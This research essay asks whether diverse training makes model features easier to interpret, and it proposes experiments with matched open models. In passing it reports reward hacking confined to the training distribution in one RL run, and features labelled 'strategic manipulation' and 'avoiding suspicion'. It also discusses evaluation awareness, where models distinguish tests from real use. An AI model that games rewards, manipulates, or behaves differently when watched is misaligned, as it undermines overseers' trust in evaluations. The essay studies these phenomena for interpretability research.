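Reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks should produce less readable features than the same amount of training across many environments. This inference rests mainly on the CoinRun experiment, which varied the number of training levels. The multi-task theorem of Vafidis and colleagues also gives it some support.

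The three studies of reinforcement learning do not fit the simple version of the diversity hypothesis well. All three used narrow training, on math or tool calls, and none reports many unreadable new features. Du and colleagues could label the features that changed most, and the labels were mundane. One explanation is that a CoinRun agent starts from random weights and must learn every feature during reinforcement learning, whereas a language model already has features from pretraining. A short course of training can reuse those features, which stay as readable as before.

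This suggests a narrower prediction that the difference should appear only in features that reinforcement learning creates. Those features may be rare in small academic experiments and more common in frontier models, which developers train for much longer. One could fairly object that this revision protects the hypothesis from unfavorable results, but it can at least be tested by checking whether the gap between narrow and broad training widens as reinforcement learning continues, as it predicts.

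Narrow training went wrong in one of Du's longer runs. The model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because it stopped showing its working and wrote only the answer. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems from other datasets. Du and colleagues describe this as reward hacking confined to the training distribution. Since the reward required the right number, the model may well have memorized the answers, much as CoinRun agents trained on few levels seem to have memorized those levels. The arithmetic features stayed active on the other problems. It would be interesting to know what replaced them on the training problems, and whether it was interpretable.

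None of the three studies compared narrow with broad training, so none can settle the matter. They also didn't have independent raters judge how readable the features were. Shportko's compact set of features makes tool use easy to control, but a feature can control behavior well without having a meaning that anyone can state. The prediction would be wrong if, after equally long training, blind raters understood the features created by training in one environment as well as those created by training in fifty.

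### Plans and strategies

A model's own strategy may vary less across training than anything else, because every environment rewards a high grade. If the diversity hypothesis is right, strategies should be the hardest thing to interpret. This is the most speculative of the five inferences, partly because Hilton and colleagues did not precisely define "level of abstraction".

The latest system cards seem to support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs (diagrams of which features influenced which) as practical tools for investigating behavior. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview covers monitoring activations across many reinforcement learning transcripts, and Anthropic analyzed features for "transgressive action". *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that work, lists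 features labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", which are not low-level properties.

Pretraining probably explains much of this. Novels, court records and histories describe manipulation by thousands of people in many settings, so the examples of it vary widely even if the model's own conduct does not. But a manipulation feature could be active because the input describes manipulation, because the model is considering it, or because the model is manipulating someone. The prediction concerns only the last case. The published examples also come from a search for safety-relevant features that can be named, so a strategy with no readable feature would be unlikely to appear in a system card.

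Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the best-documented case. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic also scored later models for this awareness, using a procedure that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

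If those scores are right, researchers can already read something quite close to a strategy. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a score is a judge's opinion that a readout and a choice are related. Removing the feature and correctly predicting the new choice would be much better evidence.

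The label may also have the coin problem. Reinforcement learning tasks tend to be both artificial-looking and graded, while conversations with real users are usually neither. A feature that separates the two groups could respond to artificial scenarios, to grading, or to some mixture. To tell these apart, researchers would need graded tasks that look like ordinary use, and artificial scenarios with no grade.

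Du's arithmetic features give the prediction modest support. Removing them damaged the trained model's arithmetic, but holding them at a fixed level in the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points that training had added. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. The improvement apparently depended on a process that unfolds over many tokens, which a list of directions describes poorly. Strategies are likely to be such processes too.

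The prediction that strategies are harder to read than topics would be wrong if researchers could tell from a model's activations which of several plans it would follow on unfamiliar tasks, as accurately as they can identify the topic of a text.

### Why the predictions are hard to test

Outsiders do not know what frontier models were trained on. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the pretraining data in a short paragraph and gives no proportions. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Claude Mythos 5, lists that model's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no meaningful difference between the newest card's account of training and earlier ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Fable 5.2 had more varied training than its predecessor, let alone at which level the variety increased.

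Comparing successive models would not help much even with full disclosure, because diversity, scale and capability rise together. Suppose readability increased by *a* each time a developer doubled a model's size and by *b* each time it doubled the variety of the data. If every new model doubled both, researchers could estimate *a* + *b* but not *a* or *b* separately. This is the same kind of identifiability problem as the coin toss that depends only on μ/σ. Interpretability tools also improve over time, so a later model may seem more readable only because researchers examined it with better methods.

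Open models solve only part of this problem. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public suite of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models, but nobody trained a second Gemma on less varied text for comparison. Access to the training data would not automatically let researchers measure its diversity either. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can inspect every training example and still lack a simple description of the distribution.

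Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they work may widen as models grow. Such a gap would not be evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because a larger model's features could be easier to read than a smaller model's even if a larger number of them remain unread.

### A test with matched open models

A feasible experiment would train many small models that differ in one respect. To test coverage, researchers could generate short passages that each combine one of 20 topics with one of 20 writing styles, and train language models from scratch on only those passages. Topic and style are suitable because both affect the whole passage, whereas "red" and "square" would be separate words and easy to tell apart. Every topic and every style should be equally common, and the chosen combinations should form one connected set.

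| Combinations in training | Passages | Passages per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 400 | 4 million | 100,000 |
| 100 of 400 | 4 million | 40,000 |
| 300 of 400 | 4 million | about 13,300 |
| 40 of 400 | 16 million | 400,000 |
| 300 of 400 | 16 million | about 53,300 |

Comparing the first three rows shows the effect of coverage, and comparing the first with the fourth shows the effect of quantity. With five seeds per row, the experiment needs 25 models. Researchers would train a topic probe on combinations in the model's training data and test it on the rest. They would also fit linear maps between models from different seeds to test whether higher coverage makes the representations more alike. To test the prediction about fusion, they could train more models on data in which one topic appears in only one style and that style appears with no other topic.

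A second experiment would start from one open pretrained model and continue with reinforcement learning in 1, 4, 16 or 64 environments, with the same total number of attempts. In the one-environment condition, each seed should use a different environment, or the result could depend on which one was chosen. To vary strategy separately, researchers could build two versions of each set of environments, one where the same approach always works best, such as gathering information before acting, and one where the best approach changes from task to task. If the diversity hypothesis holds at the level of strategy, features for the model's approach should be easier to read in the second version, even though the subjects and formats are the same.

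Tools for tracking features during training already exist. Du's shared dictionary follows them through reinforcement learning, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow them across pretraining checkpoints. Researchers should train several dictionaries on each model, using different seeds, so that they don't conclude the model is unstable when only the dictionaries are.

The ratings should be fully blind, unlike those in the CoinRun study. Raters could take the two-choice test that Zimmermann and colleagues used for images, with text passages in place of the images. All passages should come from one common set, so that they give no clue about the training condition. Some trials should use uninformative examples to provide a baseline, as in the study by Colin and colleagues. Researchers should draw the features at random from those active often enough to judge.

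Testing 40 features from each of the 20 models in the second experiment, with three raters per feature, would require 2,400 sets of trials, which is feasible. The sample size would still be five models per condition, because features from the same model are not independent. Differences in capability would also complicate the comparison. Models trained in 64 environments will probably be better at new tasks, so researchers should compare them with the others both after equal training and at checkpoints with equal scores.

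Small models may have no strategies worth interpreting, in which case the experiment would not settle the fifth prediction. A laboratory could go further without revealing its data. It could post-train the same pretrained model twice, once on all its environments and once on a tenth of them for the same number of steps, and publish only the blind ratings and the share of features the two runs have in common.
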